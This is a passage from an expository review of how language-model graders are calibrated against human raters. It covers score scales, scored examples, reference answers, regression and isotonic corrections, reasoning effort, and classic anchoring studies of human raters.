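*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* also describes psychology essays on which machine marks were too high for weak work and too low for strong work. In the scoring model, this means b is too small. Correcting it would require examples from both ends of the scale.

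Mukherjee and colleagues added examples to the prompts of three open models that were grading health advice in Indian languages. The spread of the models' scores rose from 32% to 62% of the spread of human scores, while their correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. As the theory predicts, the examples changed the scale of the scores a lot and their order only a little.

But a wider spread isn't an improvement if the order is nearly random. Cronbach's result implies that a grader with a correlation of 0.12 should use only 12% of the human spread if it wants to minimize squared error. Leaving out any bias, the error as a multiple of the human variance is 1 + s² − 2rs, where s is the grader's spread as a share of the human spread and r is the correlation. It works out at about 1.05 without examples and 1.24 with them. The scores looked more human, but individual scores were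 probably further from the human ones. (The published figures are averages over the three models, so this is a rough estimate.)

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) reports the most discouraging result of these studies. Giving models examples of human judgements for each possible label barely improved their agreement with people in most cases. One suggested reason is that the prompts became too long for the models to follow.

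One exception was Claude 3 Sonnet's rating of the fluency of summaries, where the examples raised its agreement with people from 4.5% to 35.6%. Random guessing on a five-point scale would agree about 20% of the time, so without the examples the model must have been consistently choosing the wrong numbers. The examples helped most where the model's use of the scale seems to have been badly off, which is some evidence that they can correct it.

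### The range of the scale

Even a prompt without any examples usually specifies the lowest and highest scores, and these endpoints affect how closely a model's scores match people's. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. The models had thinking switched off, and everyone could give fractional scores, so a longer scale didn't allow finer distinctions. The table compares the students' average ratings with the models'. The intraclass correlation measures absolute agreement, so unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one group's scores are consistently higher.

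| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Mean absolute error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The popular 0-to-10 scale did worst, but the differences in error are small. Moving to a 0-to-5 scale reduced the average error by only about 1% of the scale. The best choice also varied with the task, with agreement highest on the 0-to-10 scale for chatbot answers and on the 0-to-100 scale for sentence similarity. People rated everything again on each scale, so some of the differences may come from changes in their scores instead of the models'. A shorter scale may be worth trying, but it can't replace information about which work deserves which score.

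### Correcting the scores afterwards

Designers can also use human marks without showing them to the model, by fitting a correction to the scores it has already given:

1. Settle on a model and a prompt, because a change to either may change the grader's scale.
2. Take a random sample of the work and have the target raters mark it.
3. Have the model score the same sample without seeing their marks.
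4. Fit a formula that converts the model's scores into the raters' marks.
5. Test the formula on marked work that played no part in the fitting, then apply it to everything else.

Suppose teachers and a model have marked the same eight essays:

| Model's score | Teachers' marks | Average teacher mark |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 5, 6 | 5.5 |

The model is three points too generous on average. Ordinary linear regression gives

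corrected score = 1.5 × model's score − 6.5

so a new essay that the model scores 7 gets a 4. On these eight essays, the mean absolute error falls from 3 to 0.5, though it would probably be larger on new ones. The correlation with the teachers' marks is 0.87 both before and after. The four essays that the model scored 7 also stay tied, even though the teachers' marks for them ranged from 3 to 5, because the formula can't restore a distinction that the model didn't make.

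The corrected scores have a standard deviation of 1.06, compared with 1.22 for the teachers' marks. This narrower spread minimizes squared error. A slope of 1.73 would match the teachers' spread but raise the mean squared error from 0.375 to 0.40. Regression is therefore better for estimating a single essay's mark, but matching the spread is better for estimating how many essays deserve a top mark.

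*Quantiles, Not Points* tests 17 corrections on held-out data, using four judges and five collections of human ratings. Fourteen significantly improved on the raw scores, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. A correction that never lowers a score when the model's score rises can hardly change this correlation, but the result was the same for corrections that could have changed the order. In this comparison, labelled examples corrected the scale of the scores but did not improve the judges' ability to tell better work from worse. The paper also reports that correction narrowed the gap in error between small and large judges, so part of a large judge's apparent advantage may be a better scale.

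Isotonic regression is a popular alternative to a straight line. It replaces each of the model's scores with the average human mark for that score, and merges neighbouring scores wherever a higher score would otherwise get a lower average. In the example it gives 2.5, 4 and 5.5, the same as the line. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it on a jury of three models that was stricter than medical experts. It fitted a separate curve for each juror and each aspect of quality, using 300 expert scores of model-written diagnoses and 30 of diagnoses from the hospital's wards. This removed the average difference between the jury and the experts but also compressed the scores, because the correction raised them all and none could go above 5.

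These methods guarantee zero average bias on the sample used for fitting, so that result isn't evidence of success. Flexible curves can also overfit the sample. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression did this when a judge's scores took only a few distinct values, and it recommends more constrained curves. Morandi recommends starting with a straight line and using a more flexible curve only if clear patterns remain in the errors. In Morandi's experiments, both kinds of correction kept the average score within 0.08 points of the target on a five-point scale, even with the smallest samples.

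For pass/fail verdicts, the designer estimates how often the judge accepts good work and how often it accepts bad work. In *Beyond Case Law*, people accepted 72% of the answers. The judge accepted 85% of those and about 3.2% of the rest. If it then passes half of a new batch, the estimated share of acceptable answers is

(0.50 − 0.032) ÷ (0.85 − 0.032) = 57%

This corrects the total without identifying which verdicts are wrong. It also assumes the judge has the same error rates on the new batch, which may not be true if the new answers are harder to judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimates and can let them differ between kinds of output.

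A correction can improve discrimination if it uses information besides the score, because two responses with the same raw score can then receive different corrected scores. Model judges often favour long responses, so *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) included length when fitting its correction, and this improved the ranking.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small models scored work an average of 23.0 and 9.5 points higher than people did. Even after the best possible linear correction, their scores would account for only about 8% and 12% of the variation in human ratings.

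The eight marked essays could instead have gone into the prompt. Examples in a prompt can show what the teachers value as well as how they use the scale, so in principle they can convey more than a fitted correction. But the model has to infer how to convert its scores to the teachers' scale, usually without seeing how it would have scored those essays unaided, whereas a fitted correction uses the model's and teachers' scores directly.

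In direct comparisons so far, fitted statistical corrections have worked better than examples in the prompt alone. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), corrections that used a small number of human labels consistently improved on raw model judgements, while examples in the prompt performed poorly by comparison. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* fitted a mapping to the verdicts of models that already had examples in their prompts, and agreement with people more than doubled on average. The models evidently left much of the information in those examples unused, although newer models may use more of it.

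## Experiments that vary anchors and reasoning together

A typical grading prompt uses both anchors and deliberation: it gives the model material to compare the work with and tells it to think before it scores. Whether both are worth using depends on how they combine. If a grader can work out much of a set of criteria for itself, reasoning should help most when the criteria are missing, but if it needs reasoning to apply the criteria, reasoning should help most when they are present.

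Testing whether anchors and reasoning strengthen or partly replace each other takes an experiment with four conditions: anchors only, reasoning only, both and neither. The interaction is the benefit of reasoning with anchors minus its benefit without them. A positive interaction means that each makes the other more useful, and a negative one means that they partly replace each other.

### An early test on maths answers

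Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran a small version of this experiment without the combined condition. They had noticed that GPT-4 endorsed wrong answers to maths problems it could solve when asked separately. For ten maths questions, they asked GPT-4 to compare the answers of two weaker models, once in each order. It called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 judgements with a plain prompt, in 6 when told to solve the problem itself before grading, and in 3 when given a reference answer.

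GPT-4 also wrote the reference answer, in a separate call where it couldn't see the two answers to be graded. When it could see those answers while solving the problem, it sometimes repeated their mistakes. The reference condition was therefore also a form of deliberation, and the result mainly shows that a grader may reason better before it sees the answers.

The difference between 6 and 3 failures could easily be due to chance. The count also leaves out correct answers that GPT-4 rejected, so a judge that marked every answer wrong would have had no failures. The test is now mostly of historical interest, although Vaugrante and Hagendorff still cite it as evidence that reference answers reduce failures in maths and reasoning.

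### Criteria and reference answers with and without reasoning

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran all four conditions and separated two kinds of anchor. GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5 on BIGGEN-Bench, which covers nine types of task, such as following instructions and using tools. The prompt could include criteria, which named the quality to judge and described each of the five scores, and a reference answer that deserved a 5. GPT-4o either wrote feedback before its score or gave only a score.

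The table shows how well the average of five scores correlated with human scores. It also gives Krippendorff's alpha among the five scores, which measures how consistent GPT-4o was from one run to the next.

| In the prompt | Correlation, direct | Correlation, reasoned | Consistency, direct | Consistency, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
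| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | 0.833 | 0.896 |

Reasoning raised the correlation by 0.065 when the prompt had neither anchor and by 0.002 when it had both, so the interaction is −0.063. Most of this interaction comes from the criteria, because reasoning made almost no difference whenever they were in the prompt, even without a reference answer. A model that writes feedback without criteria has to infer what matters in an answer, and it seems to do this well enough to recover part of the information in the criteria.

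It recovers only a small part, though. Adding both anchors to the direct prompt raised the correlation by 0.242, almost four times as much as reasoning did. The scoring model gives another way to compare these gains. If we treat the human scores as true quality, a correlation of r means that the variance of the grader's error e is 1/r² − 1 times the variance of quality. For direct scoring with neither anchor, that ratio is 4.6. Reasoning reduces it to 3.2, while the two anchors reduce it to 1.3. (Human scores contain errors of their own, so all three figures are somewhat too high.)

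These anchors therefore improved the order of the scores, as we would expect of criteria and reference answers. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the anchors also raised or lowered GPT-4o's scores overall.

Correlation can, however, reveal a scale that shifts from one question to the next. Suppose two questions have two answers each, and people score the answers to each question 1 and 3. A model scores them 1 and 3 on one question but 3 and 5 on the other. The model ranks the answers to each question correctly, but its correlation with the human scores across all four answers is only 0.71. BIGGEN-Bench has separate criteria for each question, so some of the benefit of these criteria may come from keeping GPT-4o equally strict across questions. Comparing the correlations within and across questions would show how much.

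Reasoning also helps less when a designer averages several scores. With only the reference answer in the prompt, reasoning raised the correlation of GPT-4o's single most likely score by 0.064, from 0.507 to 0.571, but raised that of the average of five scores by 0.021. Averaging direct scores uses the model's uncertainty, which a single score discards. Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that when good criteria are available, averaging several direct scores is cheaper than reasoning and agrees with people about as well.

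Reasoning had a clearer effect on consistency. Without criteria, GPT-4o's five scores agreed more closely with each other when it wrote an explanation before scoring. The effect was larger on EvalBiasBench, a test that includes answers designed to appeal to a judge's biases. With criteria but no reference answer, alpha was 0.647 for direct scores and 0.869 for reasoned ones. Wang and colleagues found that an explanation narrows the distribution within a single run, and here it also brought scores from separate runs closer together. This doesn't show that the scores were more accurate, because a grader can give the same wrong score every time.

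Yamauchi and colleagues repeated the reasoned conditions with a weaker grader, Llama-3.1-70B. Removing both anchors lowered its correlation from 0.641 to 0.346, and GPT-4o's from 0.666 to 0.487. The weaker model depended more on the anchors, perhaps because it was worse at working out its own criteria.

They also shortened the level descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation, slightly above describing all five. This is plausible because two anchors can fix a straight-line scale, but in Reilly's interview experiment, anchoring every point protected best against bias. The results may differ because the experiments used different measures. A correlation would barely change if the model gave a 4 to all the middling answers that people gave a 3. A designer who only wants to rank answers can probably leave out the middle descriptions, but one who uses 3 as a pass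 mark should check the scores before doing so.

### What detailed prompts do to leniency

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment is more useful for the question of scale because its measures depend on how high or low the scores are. In their pass/fail task, ten models judged answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to 600 very difficult questions. Each model used three prompts, at low and medium reasoning effort. The base prompt was minimal, the short one added instructions and four examples, and the long one had 14 worked examples, a list of principles and a step-by-step procedure.

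Leniency, the share of mistakes in which a judge wrongly passed an answer, fell from 81.3% with the base prompt to 52.4% with the long one. Leniency was 66.9% at low reasoning effort and 69.2% at medium, not a significant difference. Accuracy barely changed in either comparison. On these figures, the models' cut-off for passing an answer shifted with the prompt but not with reasoning effort.

The share can fall because a judge wrongly passes fewer answers or wrongly fails more. We can tell these apart by the number of mistakes in each condition. The last column shows how many percentage points the pass rate was above the correct one.

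| Condition | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Leniency | Excess pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 330 | 76 | 81.3% | 2.1 |
| Short prompt with examples | 283 | 103 | 73.3% | 1.5 |
| Long prompt | 249 | 226 | 52.4% | 0.2 |
| Low reasoning effort | 431 | 213 | 66.9% | 1.2 |
| Medium reasoning effort | 431 | 192 | 69.2% | 1.3 |

(Each row for a prompt covers 12,000 verdicts, and each row for effort covers 18,000.)

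The long prompt almost eliminated the excess in the pass rate, but mostly by making the judges fail more good answers. Wrong passes fell by 81, while wrong fails rose by 150. This resembles raising a pass mark, which corrects the pass rate without making the judges any better at telling good answers from bad ones.

Most of the extra wrong fails come from two models. With the base prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrongly passed 19 answers and wrongly failed 4. With the long prompt, it wrongly passed 22 and wrongly failed 54. GPT-5.6 Terra changed in much the same way. These models weren't very lenient with the base prompt, and the long prompt made them too strict. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most lenient model, wrongly passed 74 answers with the base prompt and still wrongly passed 61 with the long one. The same anchors overcorrected some graders and hardly changed another, as one would expect if the prompt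 pushed every model towards strictness without indicating how far each was from the right cut-off.

The labels complicate this reading. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct. They resolved the other 47 answers by hand. Of the 150 extra wrong fails, 125 were on answers where the judges nearly all agreed, so the only evidence against the strict judges is that the others outvoted them. The long prompt told models to fail an answer for a single critical error in its reasoning, even if the final result looked plausible. Some of the fails counted as wrong may therefore reflect real flaws that judges with shorter prompts ignored.

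On the 47 answers with labels resolved by hand, the long prompt looks better. Wrong passes fell from 297 to 229, wrong fails rose from 62 to 87, and accuracy improved from 61.8% to 66.3%. The pass rate was still 15 points too high, down from 25. Reasoning effort made almost no difference, although these were the hardest answers to judge and extra reasoning should have helped here if it helped anywhere in the experiment. The pass rate was about 20 points too high at both effort settings, and accuracy was 64.5% at low effort and 64.2% at medium.

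This still doesn't establish that anchors help more than deliberation. The long prompt combines several changes, and a sentence telling the model to fail any answer with a critical error might have moved the cut-off without any examples. Every judge also had the verified correct answer. Low and medium are neighbouring reasoning settings, and the experiment did not test the highest setting or switch reasoning off.

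The averages for reasoning effort also hide some changes in individual models. Going from low to medium effort raised Qwen's leniency from 50.0% to 77.6% and lowered DeepSeek's from 50.8% to 38.6%. Each figure is based on 49 to 70 mistakes, so some of the change is noise, but the results suggest that reasoning can shift a model's cut-off in either direction. Changing the model had the largest effect, altering leniency by an average of 23.2 points, compared with 18.1 for the prompt and 2.3 for reasoning effort.

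Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models rate how toxic or how positive sentences were, and compared the results with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people. They varied the prompt but not the reasoning effort. For toxicity, the typical bias on a seven-point scale was 0.21 points with the base prompt, 0.16 with the short one and 0.12 with the long one. For sentiment, it was about 0.07 with all three. Models have probably been trained on so many examples of positive and negative sentences that they already use the same scale as people.

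Anchors were most useful where the numbers on a scale were easy to misread. Much of the improvement for toxicity involved one scale, which ran from −3 to 3. A harmless sentence should score −3, but zero looks like the natural score for something neutral, and models rated sentences too high. The longer prompts made it clearer what each number meant. Without that scale, the typical bias was 0.14, 0.10 and 0.11, so the short prompt, with only three scored examples, corrected the level of the scores as well as the long one.

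### Structured reasoning in maths grading

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment compares two amounts of reasoning, but reasoning can also differ in kind. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026), a study from the ICLR machine-learning conference, compares free reasoning, structured reasoning and comparison with a reference answer. It tests five models on two collections of human-graded competition-maths solutions, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench.

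Free reasoning often made the models' scores less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with human grades. Yamauchi and colleagues found the opposite for consistency. One possible explanation is that a competition proof gives a model more chances to make mistakes. If a model finds a gap in the third step in one run and misses it in another, the two scores will be very different, whereas a model that scores without reasoning may make the same rough guess each time.

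Structured reasoning restored the lost consistency and often improved agreement with people compared with scoring without reasoning. The benefit was greatest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. This fits the MABGrader results described earlier, in which a model argued for every possible grade, and the gains from having Gemini divide a solution into steps, each worth a certain number of marks. In each case the structure makes the grader consider something it might otherwise skip.

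In the study, however, three more elaborate procedures consistently did worse than simpler methods: G-Eval, in which the model writes its own evaluation steps before scoring; Chain-of-Verification, in which it drafts a verdict and then questions it; and debate. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether debate improves a model's grading, and like the mock-jury experiments, it gives little reason for optimism.

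The most reliable method was a single prompt that told the model to compare the student's solution explicitly with a reference answer. It was among the three best methods on all five models and the best on three. This method is partly an anchor and partly an instruction about how to reason, so its success doesn't show which of the two matters more. A reference answer in a model's prompt can have little effect on its grading, and the instruction to compare may be what makes the reference useful.

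The ranking of methods is based on correlation with human grades. In the RefGrader experiment, a reference solution improved the grader's ranking of the work but hardly changed the average error. A comparison with a reference could have the same limitation, so a designer who needs accurate marks would still have to check for bias.

### More reasoning about research proposals

The clearest case against the hypothesis comes from TASTE, in which Baig and colleagues tested whether models share AI safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. In each of the test's 92 pairs, a researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion stage had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The models received the researchers' rubric and some background on the reviewers,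 and predicted which proposal a particular researcher preferred.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was right 48% of the time at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. In a harder version, it saw one proposal at a time and predicted each one's score from 1 to 5, and Baig and colleagues checked whether the predicted scores put each pair in the right order. Accuracy again rose 12 points, from 46% to 58%. Adding scored examples of the researchers' judgements to the rubric didn't improve Fable 5's accuracy, which was 59% with them.

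The twelve-point gain on 92 pairs amounts to only 11 pairs. If the runs at the two settings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about seven points. The pairs also overlap, since they draw on just 50 proposals, four of which appear ten times each. But Fable 5 also improved at higher effort on the 52 pairs that don't involve those four, reaching 62%. The gain is probably real, though its size is uncertain. No other model improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test.

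Fable 5's improvement seems to have depended on the rubric. The table shows accuracy under four prompts for the five models that Baig and colleagues highlight. The figures for the rubric alone match the results at maximum effort, so the other prompts presumably used maximum effort too.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
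| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

If so, Fable 5 scored 48% with the rubric and little reasoning, 46% with a lot of reasoning and no rubric, and 60% with both the rubric and a lot of reasoning. Guessing would give 50%, so the model did better than guessing only when it had a standard to reason about. Baig and colleagues don't report a score for little reasoning without the rubric, so we can't calculate the interaction, but it would almost certainly be positive. In Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment, the interaction was negative.

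The content of the anchors may explain this difference. Yamauchi and colleagues' criteria were specific to each question and described every score, which left GPT-4o little to work out. The rubric for TASTE consists of general principles, such as penalizing a proposal that adds nothing to a well-known paper but not one that merely picks the wrong model or dataset, since that is easy to fix. Applying these principles takes knowledge of the field and some thought. Reasoning should matter more when the grader has to apply a general rule than when it only has to match an answer to a description.

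The prompt also specified whose judgement Fable 5 should predict. In another version, the models gave their own opinion of the proposals instead of modelling a researcher, and more reasoning generally helped less. A model may know something about how safety researchers think, and reasoning may help it use that knowledge once the prompt makes it relevant. This is consistent with the theory, because the knowledge is already in the model's weights.

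### What the examples taught

In TASTE, models saw feedback on 30 research questions with three proposals each, including scores, rankings and comments from several researchers. The prompt told them to study "how harsh or lenient the numbers run". Adding the feedback and this instruction to the rubric raised accuracy for 12 of the 19 models tested, lowered it for six and left one unchanged. The average gain was about three points, and the changes ranged from a loss of ten points for Opus 5 to a gain of 12 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Differences of this size on 92 pairs could partly be noise.

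Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that models given examples often relied on crude heuristics, such as checking which research techniques a particular researcher liked. One model justified its choice between two proposals by describing the researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" who marked down work based on synthetic data and had given a 2 to a proposal similar to the one it rejected.

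On this explanation, the model had learned the researcher's usual score and how rarely that person gave a 4, which is what scored examples are supposed to convey. But the same researcher had scored both proposals in the pair, so the scoring convention applied equally to both and couldn't show which was better. The model needed the researcher's reasons for preferring one idea to another, and without them it relied on surface features.

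A single researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so a rule about that person's tastes can also raise accuracy without improving a model's judgement of research. Because of the crude heuristics, Baig and colleagues used the rubric without examples for their main results.

TASTE therefore counts against the idea that anchors are always more useful than reasoning, but it provides little evidence about scale calibration. The version with one proposal at a time could test this directly, since the models predicted scores on the researchers' scale. The researchers' scores averaged about 2.5. If a model's predictions averaged 3.5 with the rubric alone and 2.5 with examples, the examples would have corrected its scale even if its accuracy on pairs stayed the same. Running both versions of the prompt at low and maximum effort would cover all four conditions with a measure that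 detects whether scores are too high or too low overall.

Maximum effort also failed to remove a bias from seeing the question that had prompted each proposal. Under the rubric, neither the researchers nor the models were supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered that question. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it was right 69% of the time on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, but only 31% of the time on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the shared-question pairs to 47%.

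The models' explanations suggest why. In pairs that shared a question, 42% of the explanations were based mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% in the other pairs. Warning the grader about a bias didn't stop it, as with rater error training. Hiding the question worked better, although with 18 pairs the improvement amounts to about three more correct answers.

### Reasoning reconstructed from human scores

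If scored examples teach a model what people decided but not why, one remedy is to supply the reasons. People rarely write these down when they rate hundreds of items, so *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang et al., 2026) uses a language model to reconstruct them. The model reasons about an item several times, and the method keeps only the reasoning that ends in the score a person gave, a technique called rejection sampling.

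Suppose a teacher gave an essay a 4, and a model that reasons about it 32 times gives it a 7 in 20 cases, a 6 in nine and a 4 in three. The method keeps only the three explanations that led to a 4. In those, the model might point out that the essay never answers an objection it raises, while in the other 29 it might praise the vocabulary. Over many essays, the kept explanations should show which faults this teacher takes seriously.

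Zhang and colleagues trained open models on the reconstructed reasoning and used it to write clearer guidelines for proprietary models, whose weights they couldn't change. Both methods improved the models' agreement with human ratings, and the guidelines also made different models agree more with each other.

This experiment combines anchors and deliberation more closely than any of the others. A reasoning trace can't carry information about a convention that is in neither the prompt nor the weights, as discussed in the theory section. Here, however, the human scores determine which traces are kept, so those traces do carry such information. GPT-4's explanations in the TRACT experiment may also have carried information about a standard, but only GPT-4's own, whereas rejection sampling can target the standard of a particular group of people.

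The method works less well the further a grader is from the right scale. If a model reaches the teacher's score in 10% of its attempts, 32 attempts will produce at least one usable explanation about 97% of the time. If it reaches that score in only 1% of attempts, the chance falls to about 28%. Gemini almost never gave an olympiad solution less than 3 marks with the basic prompt, so the method would find few explanations for the 1s and 2s, which Gemini most needed to learn. The training data would then overrepresent work on which the model and the teacher already agreed.

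An explanation can also give the right score for the wrong reason. One of the three surviving explanations might justify its 4 by citing a grammatical error that isn't in the essay. Comparing its score with the human score wouldn't reveal this, and a model trained on such explanations could learn to look for faults until it reaches a suitably low score. The average and spread of its scores would be right, but it might penalize the wrong essays. To test whether the reconstructed reasons help, an experiment would have to compare training on them with training on the same human scores alone, and report both bias and correlation.

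## Experiments that change which anchor is used

Poorly chosen anchors can move a grader's scores further from the target raters' scale. Several experiments keep the graded work the same and change only the anchor, so any consistent change in the scores must come from the anchor.

### Anchors that attract and anchors that repel

In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (Sherif, Taub and Hovland, 1958), six students lifted weights of 55 to 141 grams and rated them from 1 (lightest) to 6 (heaviest). Each student made 300 judgements per session. In the first session the students had no anchor and used all six numbers about equally often. In nine later sessions they lifted an anchor before each weight, and the experimenter told them to call the anchor a 6. The anchor weighed 141 grams in one session and more in the others, up to 347 grams.

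The 141-gram anchor, which matched the heaviest weight in the set, pulled the ratings up towards it, an effect psychologists call assimilation. Distant anchors pushed the ratings down and squeezed them into a narrower part of the scale, an effect called contrast. All six students showed this pattern with only minor variation. Two smaller experiments, with four and three participants, had the same result with anchors at the light end.

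The students who showed contrast may simply have been using the anchor as a scored example, which would not be a bias. If 347 grams is a 6, 55 grams is a 1 and the numbers are evenly spaced, then 141 grams should be rated about 2.5, so lower and more compressed ratings are correct on the new scale. Assimilation is harder to justify. The 141-gram anchor only told the students to call the heaviest weight a 6, which they should have done anyway, yet their ratings as a whole went up.

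If the designer of an essay grader uses a prize-winning journalist's article as the example of a 6, the grader may give a whole class of 14-year-olds 1s and 2s. Those scores would be right if the students' teachers reserve a 6 for writing that good. But if the designer picked the article only because it was excellent, the grader has learned a scale that nobody else uses.

Whether an anchor produces attraction or contrast depends on more than distance. Strack and Mussweiler argue in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* that considering an anchor brings related information to mind, which then influences the next judgement. In one of their three studies, contrast appeared when that information was unrepresentative and the two things being judged were different enough. The model experiments below don't vary an example's distance from the graded work, so we don't know whether, or at what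 distance, attraction would turn into contrast for a language model.

### Examples that are true but untypical

An example can mislead even if it describes something that really happened. Murphy and Constans (1987), in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, had 180 people watch videotaped lectures and rate them. The scales included examples of good or bad behaviour that the lecturer had shown on the tape but that weren't typical of the lecture. Ratings moved towards the examples on the scale.

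Suppose a lecturer speaks clearly for an hour, loses her place once, and answers one question with a vivid example. If "loses place in notes" is printed near the bottom of the scale, raters recognize it and mark her down. If the form instead has "answers a question with a vivid example" near the top, they mark her up.

Half the participants read the scales before the lecture and half only afterwards, but the timing made no significant difference to the bias. Murphy and Constans infer that the examples probably affected what people remembered, not what they noticed while watching. Two follow-up studies in *Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* found no sign that a biased example for one quality affected ratings of the others.

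A model with the whole essay in its prompt has less to remember, so this bias might be weaker. But it could still give too much weight to a sentence that happens to match a level description, much as the models in TASTE relied on crude heuristics when they had examples. An experimenter could test this by writing a level description that matches one atypical sentence in each essay, then moving that description up or down the scale.

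### Which essays represent the scale

Exam boards usually illustrate each score in a rubric with anchor papers, which are real pupils' essays. In *Operationalizing the Rubric*, Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2003) tested how much the choice of anchor papers affects scores. They used writing by 317 American pupils in grade 3, 180 in grade 5 and 172 in grade 8. Raters applied the same rubric throughout, but the anchor papers came from the pupils' own grade in one condition and from all three grades in the other.

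How good the writing was judged to be depended on the anchor papers. Popp and colleagues call these papers the rubric's "operational definition", meaning that in practice they determine what the rubric's words mean. The later journal article, *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009), reports that the scores differed in both level and rank order.

The level changes because raters judge "well organized" relative to the anchor, which may be a nine-year-old's best essay or a fourteen-year-old's. The change in order suggests that raters also learn what to value from anchor papers, as they do from frame-of-reference training. If the example of a high score has lively ideas and poor spelling, raters may rank a lively, misspelled essay above a neat, dull one.

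The two conditions had different raters. Twelve scored the writing using anchor papers from all three grades, while six or seven scored each set using anchor papers from a single grade. The 2009 article assumes that the anchor papers, rather than the groups' overall severity, caused the differences, but randomly assigning raters would have provided stronger evidence.

Linn, Kiplinger and Chapman (1992) found that level and order separated more clearly when American states scored each other's pupils. At a four-day workshop, readers from three other states marked each state's papers using their own standard procedures. Some pairs of states ordered the papers almost as similarly as raters within one state would, but one state's scores were much higher overall than the other's. This resembles the theory section's example of two schools with different conventions. However, the states' whole procedures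 differed, so the anchor papers may account for only part of the gap.

### The score attached to a reference answer

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began the study reported in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after using a model to grade a financial advice assistant at work. When they added one example of a 4-point response to the prompt, the scores of unrelated responses shifted.

They had five models score responses from 1 to 5, changing one part of the prompt at a time. The baseline prompt described the levels in order from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. Two of their datasets have human scores, BiGGen Bench for 2,780 responses and FLASK for 2,001. The table shows how many scores changed on BiGGen Bench for the largest and smallest effects of model size they discuss.

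| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 down to 1 | 24% | 46% |
| Levels listed in random order | 23% | 35% |
| Letter grades instead of numbers | 18% | 31% |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 17% | 33% |
| Reference answer added, labelled 5 | 46% | 36% |

The first four changes add no information about quality, so a perfect grader would ignore them. They changed many individual scores but had little effect on GPT-4o's correlation with human scores, which was 0.57 at baseline and between 0.56 and 0.60 afterwards. For most models, the overall distribution of scores didn't change much either. Rewording a scale therefore seems to act more like random error than like a consistent shift up or down.

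Reference answers had a stronger and more regular effect. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give the responses scores similar to the reference's. With no reference, DeepSeek had given more than half of the responses a 5. A reference labelled 5 didn't have the same effect, and it led to the best or nearly the best correlation with human scores.

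A grader that used a 2-point example properly would still give a 5 to a much better response, so the bunching of scores around the reference's score looks like drift towards that number. The bunching also fits the algebra in the theory section, where one example isn't enough to fix the scale.

But the experiment can't separate the effect of a reference's score from the effect of its text. The 5-point references came with the datasets, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the others to match the level descriptions. A 2-point reference was therefore a weaker answer as well as a lower score, and no human rater had given it that score. Changing only the score and keeping the text the same would show how much of the effect comes from the score.

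### Frequent and recent labels

The balance and order of the examples in a prompt also matter. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Calibrate Before Use* with GPT-3, an early large language model. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version four film reviews labelled positive or negative, and its accuracy in classifying new reviews ranged from 54% to 93% depending only on the order of the examples.

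In one experiment, a language model favoured labels that were common among the examples in its prompt and labels that appeared near the end. The second bias could outweigh the first. After three positive examples followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive.

These habits mostly shifted the model's cut-off without harming its ability to tell positive reviews from negative ones. One prompt biased the model so strongly towards "positive" that it made many mistakes, but raising the probability required to call a review positive from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate.

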